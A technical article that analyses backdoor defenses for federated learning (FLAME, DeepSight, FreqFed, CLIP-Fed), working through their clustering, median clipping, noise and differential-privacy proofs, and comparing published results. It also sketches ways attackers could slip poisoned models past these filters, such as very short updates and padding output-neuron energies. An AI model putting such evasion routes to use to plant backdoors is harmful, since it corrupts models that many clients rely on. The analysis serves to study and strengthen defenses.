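Nguyen and colleagues describe comparing updates, but their pseudocode compares the full client models, W₁ to Wₙ, and the difference matters a good deal. Their description of the encrypted version also calls the same Wᵢ a "local update". The server more likely compares client models, because the pseudocode is more precise than the prose and explicitly subtracts the global model when it computes lengths.

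Suppose the global model G has a norm of 10, and two updates u and v each have a norm of 1 and are at right angles to G and to each other. The cosine distance between the updates is 1. Between the client models G + u and G + v, it is

1 − 100 / 101 ≈ 0.01

Changing the length of u has no effect on the first distance but a large effect on the second:

| Length of u | Distance between updates | Distance between client models |
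| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.296 |

For client models, a tenfold increase in the length of one update makes the distance about thirty times as large.

There is a simple approximation behind these numbers. When updates are short compared with the global model and at right angles to it,

d(G + u, G + v) ≈ ‖u − v‖² / (2‖G‖²)

The right-hand side is the squared Euclidean distance between the updates, divided by the same number for every pair of clients. (If the updates are not perpendicular to G, only their perpendicular components count.) HDBSCAN's merge order depends only on how the distances rank, and squaring them or dividing them all by the same number does not change their ranking. So a filter that compares client models by cosine distance builds almost the same merge tree as one that compares updates by Euclidean distance, the measure that cosine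 distance was supposed to improve on.

This partly helps the defender, because an attacker who greatly lengthens an update moves it away from the others and makes it easier to detect, even before clipping. But an honest client that sends a long update because it has more data will also look like an outlier.

Short updates are more of a problem. In the table, the update with a length of 0.1 is at right angles to v, yet its client model is only half as far from G + v as a normal client's would be. A short enough update always puts the client model near the global model, among the honest clients' models, whichever way the update points. This would not work if the server compared updates. A short update also has less influence on the average, so a single one may do little harm. But when the server compares client models, the filter no longer does what Nguyen and colleagues designed it to do,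 which is to reject clients for their direction alone.

If all updates become half as long during training, the cosine distances between them stay the same, but the cosine distances between client models fall to about a quarter of their size. This is another reason a fixed DBSCAN radius would be hard to use on client models.

### What public code compares

The GitHub repository zhmzm/FLAME contains an unofficial implementation that uses the hdbscan library. Its developers, who have also published a backdoor attack, report results for the whole defense on CIFAR-10 against BadNet, a basic backdoor attack. FLAME reduced backdoor accuracy from 70.2% to 3.3% with IID data and from 70.5% to 7.2% with non-IID data. Main-task accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points in both cases. These results suggest that the defense also works when others implement it, at least against an attack that does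 not try to evade it.

This code compares client models without first subtracting the global model. A user quoted the relevant function in the issue *TL;DR:在实现FLAME的聚类时包含了BN统计量* (roughly, "the clustering includes BN statistics"). The function concatenates everything that a client's model stores, except for one type of counter, and passes the result to HDBSCAN. Yordanov also describes the filter as removing "updates" with a large angular deviation, but the workflow diagram shows the client models W₁ to Wₙ as the inputs to clustering.

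Many image classifiers use batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network and stores running averages of their mean and variance. These statistics record what the client's data looked like inside the network, and training does not adjust them to reduce errors as it does the weights. The function still includes them in the comparison. Since large entries have the most influence on a cosine, a few large variances could outweigh millions of small weights. The filter might then reject an honest client because its photographs are darker than other clients', or admit a poisoned model because its statistics look ordinary.

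## FLAME's second half: clipping to the median and adding noise

Because the filter can miss poisoned models, FLAME's server takes two more steps in each round after clustering. It shortens long updates so that no client can dominate the average, and it adds random noise to the new global model to remove what remains of a backdoor.

Clipping and adding noise both come from earlier work. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested them against their own attack on a word predictor, with 1,000 participants per round. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did, because the attack moves the backdoored model further from the global model. But settings strict enough to stop the backdoor also seriously damaged ordinary predictions. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes a milder version that uses experiments to find how much noise is enough to limit the attack, and adds only that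 much. A deployed server cannot run such experiments because it has neither the clients' data nor the trigger. Nguyen and colleagues set out to derive the clipping bound and the noise from the updates themselves, and to prove that the noise is sufficient.

### One round with five clients

The server first measures the length of every client's update, which is the Euclidean distance e between the client model and the global model G. The clipping bound S is the median of these lengths, including those of clients that the filter has rejected. The server then multiplies each admitted update by min(1, S/e). This leaves updates shorter than S alone and shrinks longer ones to exactly S. With L admitted clients, the new global model is

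G′ = G + (1/L) · Σ min(1, S/eᵢ) · uᵢ + noise

FLAME adds noise to each weight by drawing a separate random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = λS. The noise factor λ is 0.001 for images and text and 0.01 for device traffic.

Suppose five clients send updates with lengths 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 and 6.0. The fifth client is malicious, but its update points in nearly the same direction as the honest ones, so the filter accepts it. The filter also rejects the fourth client, which is honest.

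| Client | Length | Filter | Scaling factor | Length after clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | admitted | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | admitted | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | admitted | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | rejected | – | – |
| 5 | 6.0 | admitted | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The median of all five lengths is 1.2. Before clipping, the malicious update is twice as long as the other three admitted updates combined. Clipping shortens it to 1.2, which is no greater than the length of client 3's update. The server averages the four clipped updates and, with λ = 0.001, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.0012 to each weight. The clients start the next round from this noisy model.

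### Why the median

If fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the median update length always lies between the lengths of the shortest and longest honest updates. It cannot exceed every honest length, because more than half of all the lengths would then be below the median. For the same reason, it cannot be less than every honest length. An average does not have this protection, because a single client could raise it without limit.

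Attackers can still move the median within the honest range. If three honest clients send updates with lengths 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, two attackers can raise the median to 1.2 by sending very long updates or lower it to 0.8 by sending very short ones. Lowering the median also reduces the noise, which is proportional to it.

Including the rejected clients in the median protects it when the filter fails. Suppose 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the filter admits 51 clients, including all 40. The attackers would be a majority of the admitted clients and could set the median of that group at will, but they would still be a minority of all 100.

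Honest updates get shorter during training, so a fixed clipping bound that suits early rounds would later let an attacker send an update several times as long as anyone else's. The median shrinks with the honest updates, but clipping to it always shortens about half of all updates, even if nobody is malicious.

Other researchers had already used median clipping to protect privacy. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) found that it worked well on a range of federated learning problems and removed the need to tune the bound. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a fixed bound, measuring how many attackers a model could provably withstand. The median did better on CIFAR images and tweets but worse on handwritten digits. *An Adaptive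 Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) still uses the median, setting each round's bound to the median length from the round before, with a fixed minimum.

### How much noise this is

The noise has a standard deviation σ of only a thousandth of S, but the server adds it to every weight. Across p weights, its total length is about σ√p. This is about 1.6S for FLAME's image model, which has about 2.7 million weights, about 4.5S for the word predictor and about 7S for the traffic model. In all three, the noise is longer than the average of the clipped updates, which can be no longer than S.

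But the noise has no preferred direction, so its standard deviation in any one direction is only λS. If the filter admits 100 clients, a single poisoned update of length S moves the average by 0.01S in its own direction. That shift is as large as the typical noise in that direction for traffic data, and ten times as large for images and text. Twenty poisoned updates pointing the same way would move the average by 0.2S. The noise therefore can't remove a backdoor by canceling the attacker's contribution. It could still work by disturbing the many weights the backdoor depends on, if ordinary predictions tolerate the disturbance better than the backdoor does.

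### Theorem 1: enough privacy means no backdoor

Nguyen and colleagues base their proof on differential privacy, a mathematical definition of how little a computation may reveal about any one record in its data. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record and any set R of possible results,

Pr[M(D₁) in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) in R] + δ

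Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. With ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, for example, adding one record can raise the probability of a result from 1% to at most about 1.6%. The standard way to achieve this is to add normally distributed noise. Its size depends on the sensitivity Δ, the largest change in the output that one record can cause:

σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

To apply this to backdoors, Nguyen and colleagues take D₁ to be clean data and D₂ to be poisoned data. If the algorithm is likely to produce the same model from both, the poison has had no effect. According to Theorem 1, a differentially private model is free of backdoors if the server adds noise with standard deviation λS, where λ = (1/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)). This is the standard formula with the clipping bound S in place of the sensitivity.

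The idea that noise makes a model ignore poisoned data comes from Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*. They trained image models on handwritten digits mixed with a few letters and used each model's errors to find the letters. When letters made up 10% of the data, adding a suitable amount of noise during training raised the detection score from 72 to 97 out of 100, but when they made up only 0.1%, the same noise lowered the score from almost 100 to 90. In these tests, one trainer held all the data and could limit each example's influence.

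A federated server has no access to the examples, so Nguyen and colleagues need a further argument. They imagine adding noise to each client model separately, in proportion to that model's sensitivity Δᵢ. Averaging n such models gives the ordinary average plus noise with variance

σ² = λ² · (Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₙ²) / n²

The server can therefore add all the noise at once, after averaging. This part of the proof is sound, but the server doesn't know the sensitivities. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the sensitivities grow with the length of the update, and replace the whole fraction with S².

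That replacement does not follow. If every sensitivity equals S, the fraction is nS²/n², or S²/n. The standard deviation should then be λS/√n, which for 100 clients is a tenth of what FLAME uses. FLAME therefore adds more noise than the argument justifies. This does not weaken the defense, but it undermines the claim that the noise is the minimum needed. There is also no proof that S limits the sensitivity. S is the length of a typical update in one round, whereas sensitivity is the largest change that a different record could cause.

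### The privacy parameters

Theorem 1 also sets no upper limit on ε. Any amount of noise, however small, matches some value of ε, so under the theorem any amount would be enough. Whether the theorem guarantees anything depends on the ε values Nguyen and colleagues use, which are 3705 for images, 395 for traffic and 4191 for text.

Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, state the standard noise formula only for ε between 0 and 1, as do Du and colleagues. Balle and Wang also prove that it cannot hold for large ε. The formula makes the noise shrink in proportion to 1/ε, but the noise must in fact be at least Δ/√(2ε), which shrinks much more slowly. If the sensitivity is S, as FLAME's formula assumes, λ must therefore be at least 1/√(2ε):

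| Task | ε | λ in FLAME | Smallest λ that could give this ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 3705 | 0.001 | 0.0116 |
| Device traffic | 395 | 0.01 | 0.0356 |
| Text | 4191 | 0.001 | 0.0109 |

FLAME's noise is too small by a factor of between 3 and 12 to provide even this level of privacy.

More noise would not make the guarantee meaningful, because differential privacy at these values of ε rules out almost nothing. The definition lets an event's probability grow by a factor of e³⁹⁵, which is more than 10¹⁷¹, so an event with a probability of one in 10¹⁷¹ on clean data could become certain on poisoned data without violating it.

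The theory that Nguyen and colleagues build on also requires a small ε. Du and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much worse a private model does on outliers than on normal data, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with a single outlier, the bound is at most 1 − 2(e^ε − 1), which is negative once ε exceeds about 0.41. A negative bound doesn't show that the model does worse on outliers.

FLAME fares better under the definition of sensitivity that Xie and colleagues give for standard private federated learning, which is the most that one client can change the result. Clipping limits this directly. If the filter admits 100 clients, each can contribute at most S/100 to the average. On traffic data, the noise is as large as this contribution, and Balle and Wang's exact formula gives an ε between 3 and 4 for one attacker in one round, using the δ of about 0.0005 implied by FLAME's values of ε and λ.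 This guarantee is modest. On images and text, the noise is only a tenth of one client's contribution, and ε is at least 50. Forty attackers acting together on traffic data would raise ε to at least 800. Privacy also weakens with every round, and this calculation ignores the filter and the median, through which one client can affect how the server treats the others.

It is not clear how Nguyen and colleagues arrived at their values. They call the values standard parameters and relate them to the sizes of the clients' datasets and the model, but add that the server can determine them empirically. λ is a round 0.001 or 0.01 in every case, so they may have chosen λ first and calculated ε from it. If so, FLAME sets its noise factor by experiment, much as earlier defenses did. The server can still work out for itself how the noise should change from round to round as updates get shorter.

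### What a proof can cover

Privacy can protect a federated model against backdoors when ε is small. Xie and colleagues prove that one malicious client cannot change a model's answer if

F₁ > e^(2ε) · F₂ + (1 + e^ε) · δ

where F₁ and F₂ are the model's average confidence in its first and second choices. For k attackers, the privacy parameter grows to kε. No confidence can exceed 1, so the condition fails when ε is large. With FLAME's parameters for traffic, the last term alone is far greater than 1.

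Xie and colleagues' guarantee covers far fewer attackers than FLAME aims to stop. They used 200 clients to train models to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. At the best ε, about 0.63, the models were still 97% accurate on ordinary images, and the proof covered up to about four malicious clients, or 2% of the total. A smaller ε did not help, because the extra noise made the models less confident. The proof also covered fewer attackers when the clients' data differed more. However, the guarantee applies to any attack those few clients could carry out, including ones not yet invented.

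Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a proof for neural networks was an open problem even for a single trainer who holds all the data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) makes progress on that simpler case. It provides guarantees for image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against attacks that combine a limited number of added or removed training examples with a trigger of limited size. The method adds noise during training and again to the image being classified, and the trainer has to train many models to compute the guarantee. This work does not carry over directly to FLAME, where a malicious client can replace its whole dataset and send any numbers it likes.

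Theorem 1 is a reason to make the noise proportional to the length of a typical update. It does not guarantee any particular limit on backdoor accuracy for the neural networks that Nguyen and colleagues tested, so experiments are needed to show whether the chosen amount of noise is enough.

### Theorem 2: angles, lengths and sensitivity

Filtering and clipping should reduce the noise that a defense needs because, by Theorem 2, backdoored models have high sensitivity when they have large weights or a large angle to the honest models. The server removes the models with large angles and shrinks those with large weights. This leaves only models with low sensitivity, so a little noise is enough.

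The proof covers only linear models, whose output is the product of a weight vector w and an input x:

f(x) = w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

Changing either the length of w or the angle θ changes the output, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity is large. But θ is the angle between the model and an input, while the filter measures the angle between two models. The two angles can behave very differently, even in the linear case.

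For example, an honest model might have weights (10, 0) and a poisoned one (10, 0.1). The cosine distance between them is 0.00005, and they have nearly the same length. On the ordinary input (1, 0), both give 10. On a trigger input of (0, 100), the honest model gives 0 and the poisoned one gives 10. Neither the filter nor clipping would distinguish the two models, but the backdoor still works. The example depends on a trigger with a very large value in a position that ordinary inputs leave empty. A rare input might have a similar effect in a neural network, and the edge-case attack tries to exploit this.

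The theorem is therefore better understood as a rule of thumb. Large angles and large weights are signs of a strong attack, but an attack with small ones may still be strong.

### Do the parts need each other?

Nguyen and colleagues tested the rule on device traffic, with 40 malicious clients out of 100. They added noise at three fixed strengths: on its own, with the filter, and with both the filter and clipping.

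| Noise (σ) | Backdoor / main-task accuracy, noise only | With filter | With filter and clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

Noise alone removes the backdoor only at a strength that makes the model nearly useless. With the filter, a tenth of that noise is enough. This is good evidence for filtering first, at least on this dataset.

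The evidence about clipping and noise is weaker. Backdoor accuracy is already 0% with the filter and the least noise, so the table cannot show that clipping further reduces the noise needed. Clipping does improve main-task accuracy, by about 20 points or more at each noise strength. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain why, or why the model with the weakest noise is less accurate with the filter than without it. The table also has no row without noise, which may not have been necessary here because the filter removed every poisoned model in their main test on this dataset. A test in which the poisoned models got past the filter provides stronger evidence. Backdoor accuracy in that test was 100% with the filter alone and 0% with all three steps.

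A separate test on the same traffic data compares the median with fixed clipping bounds. A bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy to 0%. A bound of 10 left backdoor accuracy at 100% whenever at least 35% of a malicious client's data was poisoned. With the median as the bound, backdoor accuracy stayed at 0% and main-task accuracy remained high. A fixed bound between 0.5 and 10 might have worked, but the server would have had no way to find it.

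K-means clustering with a fixed clipping bound of 1.0 and a fixed noise level of 0.01 left backdoor accuracy at 51.9% on CIFAR-10. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had used the same bound and noise level. Combining the familiar steps of clustering, clipping and adding noise is therefore not enough to stop the backdoor.

Another team reported that its attack on federated graph neural networks got past FLAME. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the team had implemented only the clustering, without clipping or noise, and later corrected its paper. The correction does not show whether the complete defense would have stopped the attack.

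### The headline results

With all three steps in place, FLAME reduced backdoor accuracy to 4% or less against each of the four main attacks:

| Attack | Dataset | Backdoor accuracy, no defense | Backdoor accuracy, FLAME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constrain-and-scale | Reddit | 100% | 0% |
| Constrain-and-scale | CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 0% |
| Constrain-and-scale | Device traffic | 100% | 0% |
| Distributed backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 3.2% |
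| Edge-case | CIFAR-10 | 42.8% | 4.0% |
| Projected gradient descent | CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 0.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues give no figures for a clean model on these triggers, so the remaining few percent could be traces of a backdoor or ordinary mistakes. They also tested FLAME against 5 backdoors for word prediction, 90 for images and 13 for network traffic from 24 types of device, and report that it stopped them all.

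They compared FLAME with six other defenses against constrain-and-scale, all of which they reimplemented themselves:

| Defense | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Device traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 81.9% | 100% |
| Krum | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Auror | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive federated averaging | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Clipping and noise without a filter | 14.0% | 0% | 14.8% |
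| Median of each weight | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FLAME | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Krum keeps the single update closest to its neighbors, and FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other too closely. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the mixed results of FoolsGold and adaptive federated averaging to their assumptions about data. FoolsGold assumes that honest clients have very different data, as Reddit users do. Adaptive federated averaging worked only on CIFAR-10, where each client held a random set of images.

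Taking the median of each weight across all client models, without clustering or noise, matched FLAME's 0% backdoor accuracy throughout the table. FLAME had higher main-task accuracy than this method, particularly on CIFAR-10.

In separate tests, *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) found a similar result when clients added noise during their own training to protect their data (ε = 1). FLAME was among the defenses that lowered backdoor accuracy, but it also lowered main-task accuracy somewhat.

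## DeepSight: group clients by what their models seem to have been trained on

Rieger and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FLAME, are mainly concerned about the honest clients that FLAME rejects. If the server treats clients with unusual data as outliers, the shared model learns nothing from them and works badly for them. Rieger and colleagues therefore want the server to estimate what kind of data each client trained on and reject models on that basis.

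DeepSight assumes that an attacker's training data are more uniform than an honest client's. In the Reddit dataset, an honest client trains on many different sentences, while a backdoor consists of one or a few. Because the server clips updates, an attacker can't make up for a weakly trained backdoor by sending a longer update, and has to train on many backdoor examples. If half of a client's training data repeat "pasta from Astoria tastes delicious", half of the words its model learns to predict come from these five, out of a vocabulary of 50,000.

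### Estimating the labels from the output layer

The output layer of a classifier has one neuron for each possible answer. Each training example mostly changes the neuron for the correct answer, so the neurons for frequent labels change most over a round. DeepSight measures the change in neuron i by its energy. This is the sum of the absolute changes in the neuron's incoming weights and in its bias, a constant that it adds to its score:

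Eᵢ = |Δbᵢ| + Σₕ |Δwᵢₕ|

The server squares the energies and divides each by their total. With P possible answers, the result is

Cᵢ = Eᵢ² / (E₁² + E₂² + … + E_P²)

Rieger and colleagues call this the normalized update energy, or NEUP. Scaling an update multiplies every energy by the same factor, which cancels out in the normalization, so neither the attacker's scaling nor the server's clipping affects the NEUP.

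For each model, the server then counts the neurons whose NEUP is above a threshold that depends on the model's largest NEUP:

ξ = max(0.01, 1/P) · C_max

This count, which Rieger and colleagues call the "threshold exceedings", roughly measures how many labels were common in the client's data. Because the energies are squared, a threshold of 1% of the largest NEUP corresponds to 10% of the largest energy. With ten classes, the threshold rises to 10% of the largest NEUP, or about 32% of the largest energy. An honest client with energies of 10, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5 and 4 has a count of 10. A client that trained mostly on images labeled "bird" might have one energy of 10 and nine of 3, for a count of 1.

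The server marks a model as suspicious if its count is no more than half the median count. As long as most clients are honest, attackers can't push the median below the lowest honest count.

### Three measures and a vote

The count is sometimes wrong, so the server also groups clients that seem to have similar data and accepts or rejects each group as a whole. The NEUPs are one of three measures it uses for grouping.

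Another measure compares what the models predict. The server has no real data, so it gives 20,000 random inputs to the global model G and to each client model W. For each possible answer, it divides the client model's probability by the global model's and averages the ratios:

DDifᵢ = (1/20,000) · Σ f(s; W)ᵢ / f(s; G)ᵢ

Here f(s; W)ᵢ is the probability that model W assigns to answer i on random input s. A model trained heavily on "delicious" tends to assign this word a higher probability even when the input is meaningless. The server calculates these division differences (DDifs) three times with different random inputs, which accounts for most of DeepSight's running time.

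The remaining measure is cosine distance. Rieger and colleagues describe it as the distance between updates, but their algorithm uses only the changes in the output layer's biases. In a ten-class image model, these are ten of the model's millions of parameters. Unlike FLAME's pseudocode, the algorithm subtracts the global model first, so scaling an update doesn't change the distance.

HDBSCAN groups the clients once by NEUP, once by cosine distance and once for each of the three sets of DDifs. It can return several clusters because DeepSight does not require any cluster to contain a majority of clients. In each grouping, two clients have distance 0 if they are in the same cluster and 1 otherwise. The server averages the three DDif distances, averages the result with the other two distances, and runs HDBSCAN again on the final distances. Suppose two clients share a cluster by NEUP and in two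 of the three DDif groupings, but not by cosine distance. Their final distance is (0 + 1/3 + 1)/3, or about 0.44. An attacker who manipulates only one of the three measures can change the final distance between two clients by at most a third.

The server rejects a final cluster if at least a third of its models are suspicious and keeps all the models in the other clusters. Rieger and colleagues chose a third because the count is more likely to miss a poisoned model than to mark an honest one. Here is an example with twelve clients:

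| Cluster | Counts | Suspicious | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six honest clients with similar data | 62, 60, 58, 57, 55, 22 | 1 of 6 | keep |
| Two honest clients with unusual vocabularies | 48, 45 | 0 of 2 | keep |
| Four malicious clients | 31, 20, 15, 12 | 3 of 4 | reject |

The median count is 46.5, so the server marks every model with a count of 23.25 or less. The vote corrects two mistakes by keeping the honest model with a count of 22 and rejecting the poisoned one with 31. FLAME would need a cluster of at least seven, so it would have to extend the group of six to the closest other clients, honest or malicious.

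An attacker whose models are placed in an honest cluster can get them accepted or get honest models rejected. If four suspicious models join nine honest ones, they make up only 31% of the cluster, and the server keeps all thirteen. If three join six honest ones, they make up exactly a third, and the server rejects all nine. In both cases, the attacker's models would have to resemble honest ones closely enough on the combined measures to be clustered with them.

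After the vote, the server clips the remaining updates to the median length of all updates, as FLAME does, but adds no noise. In the last round of training, it averages each cluster separately, including the rejected ones, and sends every client the model from its cluster. If the clusters separate honest and malicious clients cleanly, a backdoor that got past the earlier steps reaches only the attacker's clients. This per-cluster averaging doesn't work for models that have no last round, such as a keyboard model that keeps learning for as long as people use it.

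### How many honest models survive

Rieger and colleagues compared DeepSight with FLAME, then called FLGuard, against the constrain-and-scale attack. The attacker controlled 10 of 100 clients on the Reddit data and 25 of 100 on the device traffic data. Both defenses removed all the poisoned models, so their removal precision determines how many honest models they also removed.

| Dataset and defense | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy | Removal precision | Honest models removed |
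| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit, FLAME | 0% | 21.7% | 20.4% | 39 of 90 |
| Reddit, DeepSight | 0% | 22.6% | 100% | 0 of 90 |
| Device traffic, FLAME | 0% | 100% | 59.5% | 17 of 75 |
| Device traffic, DeepSight | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 of 75 |

On Reddit, FLAME kept 51 clients, the smallest number its rule allows. DeepSight kept more honest clients in these tests, but its main-task accuracy was only 0.9 percentage points higher on Reddit and no higher on device traffic.

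*FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023) also found little difference in accuracy. Both defenses stopped the constrain-and-scale attack on three datasets. DeepSight's main-task accuracy was 0.1 points higher than FLAME's on Reddit and 0.4 points higher on device traffic, but 1.7 points lower on CIFAR-10. These overall figures could hide a large loss for a few clients with unusual data, the harm that concerns Rieger and colleagues. Measuring accuracy on the rejected clients' own data would show whether this happens.

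Rieger and colleagues also tested DeepSight on traffic from 24 types of device. DeepSight reduced average backdoor accuracy from 85.8% to 0%, although on three devices the attack failed even without a defense. Average main-task accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 97.2% under attack with no defense. But main-task accuracy fell from 100% to 83.7% for one brand of light bulb and from 100% to 87.5% for a Google Home speaker. The filter removed no honest models for either device, so clipping is the more likely cause of these drops.

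Independent tests are less favorable. Dao and colleagues used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each of 3,550 clients holds one writer's samples. DeepSight wrongly removed 25.6% of the honest models, and FLAME removed 39.3%. This supports the claim that DeepSight rejects fewer honest clients than FLAME. Dao and colleagues also found that the published code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade several defenses, calculates DeepSight's cluster distances incorrectly. The error makes DeepSight much worse at detecting poisoned models, so results obtained with that code understate DeepSight's performance.

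Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, found that with no attack, DeepSight lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 64.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.8% to 31.1% on Tiny ImageNet, a harder image dataset. DeepSight also failed to stop their own attack, which flips the signs of a few unimportant weights and adapts the trigger to the model. They blame the clustering, which they found unstable on non-IID data. However, they describe DeepSight as using DBSCAN instead of HDBSCAN, so their version may differ from the original.

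### Is poisoned data more uniform?

An attacker can make the training data less uniform by poisoning less of it. In a test on device traffic with 25 malicious clients, DeepSight's filter missed 6 of the poisoned models when 8% or 10% of their training data was poisoned, and all 25 when only 5% was. Backdoor accuracy was still 0%, because clipping and averaging removed such weakly trained backdoors. Rieger and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs to poison at least 20% of the data if the server clips updates.

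The attacker can also make the backdoor itself more varied. Rieger and colleagues did this by training malicious clients to hide several phases of an attack by the Mirai malware at once. The table shows backdoor accuracy, averaged over nine types of device:

| Phases hidden | No defense | Clipping only | Filter only | DeepSight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80.3% | 56.2% | 7.4% | 0% |
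| 3 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 41.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 13.9% | 30.4% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 43.9% | 11.5% | 42.9% | 1.1% |

The premise holds for a simple backdoor, which the filter removes completely. The filter alone does little against a backdoor with three or more phases, but clipping works better as the backdoor becomes more complex. Rieger and colleagues predicted this trade-off. With three phases, neither step is enough by itself, but together they reduce backdoor accuracy to 0.6%. The filter may remove enough of the poisoned models for clipping to handle the rest.

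On CIFAR-10, the filter removed none of the 100 models, though 20 were poisoned with an ordinary backdoor that made the model label cars in front of a striped background as birds. Backdoor accuracy still fell from 100% to 0%, so clipping must have stopped the attack.

How the honest data were divided may explain why the filter found nothing. Rieger and colleagues used an "IID rate" of 0.7, which Fereidooni and colleagues define as each client drawing 70% of its images from all ten classes and the other 30% from a single class. That class then makes up 37% of the client's images, and each other class 7%. If energy is roughly proportional to how often a label occurs, only the main class passes the threshold of 32% of the largest energy, so an honest client has a count of 1. Half the median is then 0.5, but every count is at least 1 because a model's largest NEUP always exceeds the threshold,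 so the server can't mark any client.

The same thing would happen if every honest client had only one class, as in face recognition for unlocking phones. Rieger and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, again with 20 malicious clients out of 100. The filter removed no clients, but clipping kept backdoor accuracy at 0%. Main-task accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 92.2% without an attack.

This test does not cover the harder case of a few single-class clients among many varied ones. If the median count is 10, the server marks any client with a count of 5 or less, and an honest client with one class would probably have a count of 1. HDBSCAN might group it with other single-class clients or with the attackers, and the server would reject the whole group. DeepSight can therefore still reject honest clients with unusually uniform data, although it protects those whose data are unusual but varied.

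Uniform poisoned data can also mislead an outlier filter. On Reddit, DDifs varied so much more among honest models than among poisoned ones that a filter that kept the main DDif cluster treated the poisoned models as the majority and removed none of them. The same kind of filter removed every poisoned model when it used cosine distance or NEUPs. This is good evidence for combining several measures, and for using clusters only to group similar clients, without assuming that the largest cluster is honest.

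### Attacks designed against DeepSight

Rieger and colleagues assume that the attacker knows exactly how DeepSight works, and they tried several ways to evade it on device traffic:

- Malicious clients left the output layer unchanged, since the count depends on it. They could not learn the backdoor this way, even with up to 100,000 passes through their data.
- They trained their models to match the DDifs of honest ones. This fooled the DDif measure, but the other measures still exposed them.
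- They added random noise to their models at 36 different strengths. Backdoor accuracy stayed at 0%.
- Out of 200 clients, 80 malicious ones poisoned between 5% and 20% of their data, to form a chain of models linking the honest cluster to the poisoned one. The filter admitted 19 of them and rejected no honest clients. Backdoor accuracy was again 0%.

A more direct attack would manipulate the count. Energy adds up absolute changes, whether or not they affect the model's answers, so a client that can send any numbers could move the weights of otherwise unused output neurons slightly up and down until enough of them passed the threshold. Adding noise to a model is only a crude test of this attack, because the noise also damages the backdoor.

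*SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to represent an image with the trigger internally much as it would a real image of the target class, whereas most attacks train it to connect the trigger directly with the attacker's label. The backdoor then becomes part of ordinary learning, and the poisoned model should differ less from honest ones. In the paper's experiments, DeepSight had trouble even with a plain attack, which reached a backdoor accuracy of about 65% on one dataset, while FLAME kept it near zero.

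### FreqFed and CLIP-Fed: clustering a different vector

Some later defenses returned to keeping a single cluster but changed what they compare. FreqFed, by Fereidooni and colleagues, treats a client model's weights as a signal and applies the discrete cosine transform, which image compression uses to separate coarse patterns from fine detail. It keeps only the low-frequency components and uses HDBSCAN to cluster the models by the cosine distances between those components. In its standard form, the transform doesn't change cosine distances if all components are kept, so any benefit must come from dropping the high frequencies. FreqFed drops FLAME's majority rule and selects the largest cluster, whatever its size. It assumes only that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. If 45 attackers formed one cluster and the honest clients split into groups of 30 and 25, FreqFed would select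 the attackers. Fereidooni and colleagues tried to cause this on CIFAR-10 by having up to 49% of the clients send nearly identical poisoned models while each honest client had data from only one class. The honest models still formed the largest cluster, and backdoor accuracy was 0%.

CLIP-Fed, which Gai, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks*, keeps the majority rule by setting the minimum cluster size to at least half the clients. Before clustering, it uses principal component analysis to reduce each client model to the few directions in which the models differ most, because distances are less reliable when vectors have millions of entries. The chosen cluster may still contain poisoned models, so after averaging, the server retrains the global model on generated images, guided by CLIP, a model trained on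 pictures and text. Against BadNet on CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy was 2.8%, compared with 3.6% for FLAME, and main-task accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 70.8%. Leaving out either one of the two retraining steps raised backdoor accuracy to between 6% and 7.4%, higher than FLAME's. Much of CLIP-Fed's advantage therefore seems to come from repairing the model after averaging. The paper does not compare the filter with and without principal component analysis, so it is unclear how much that step helps.

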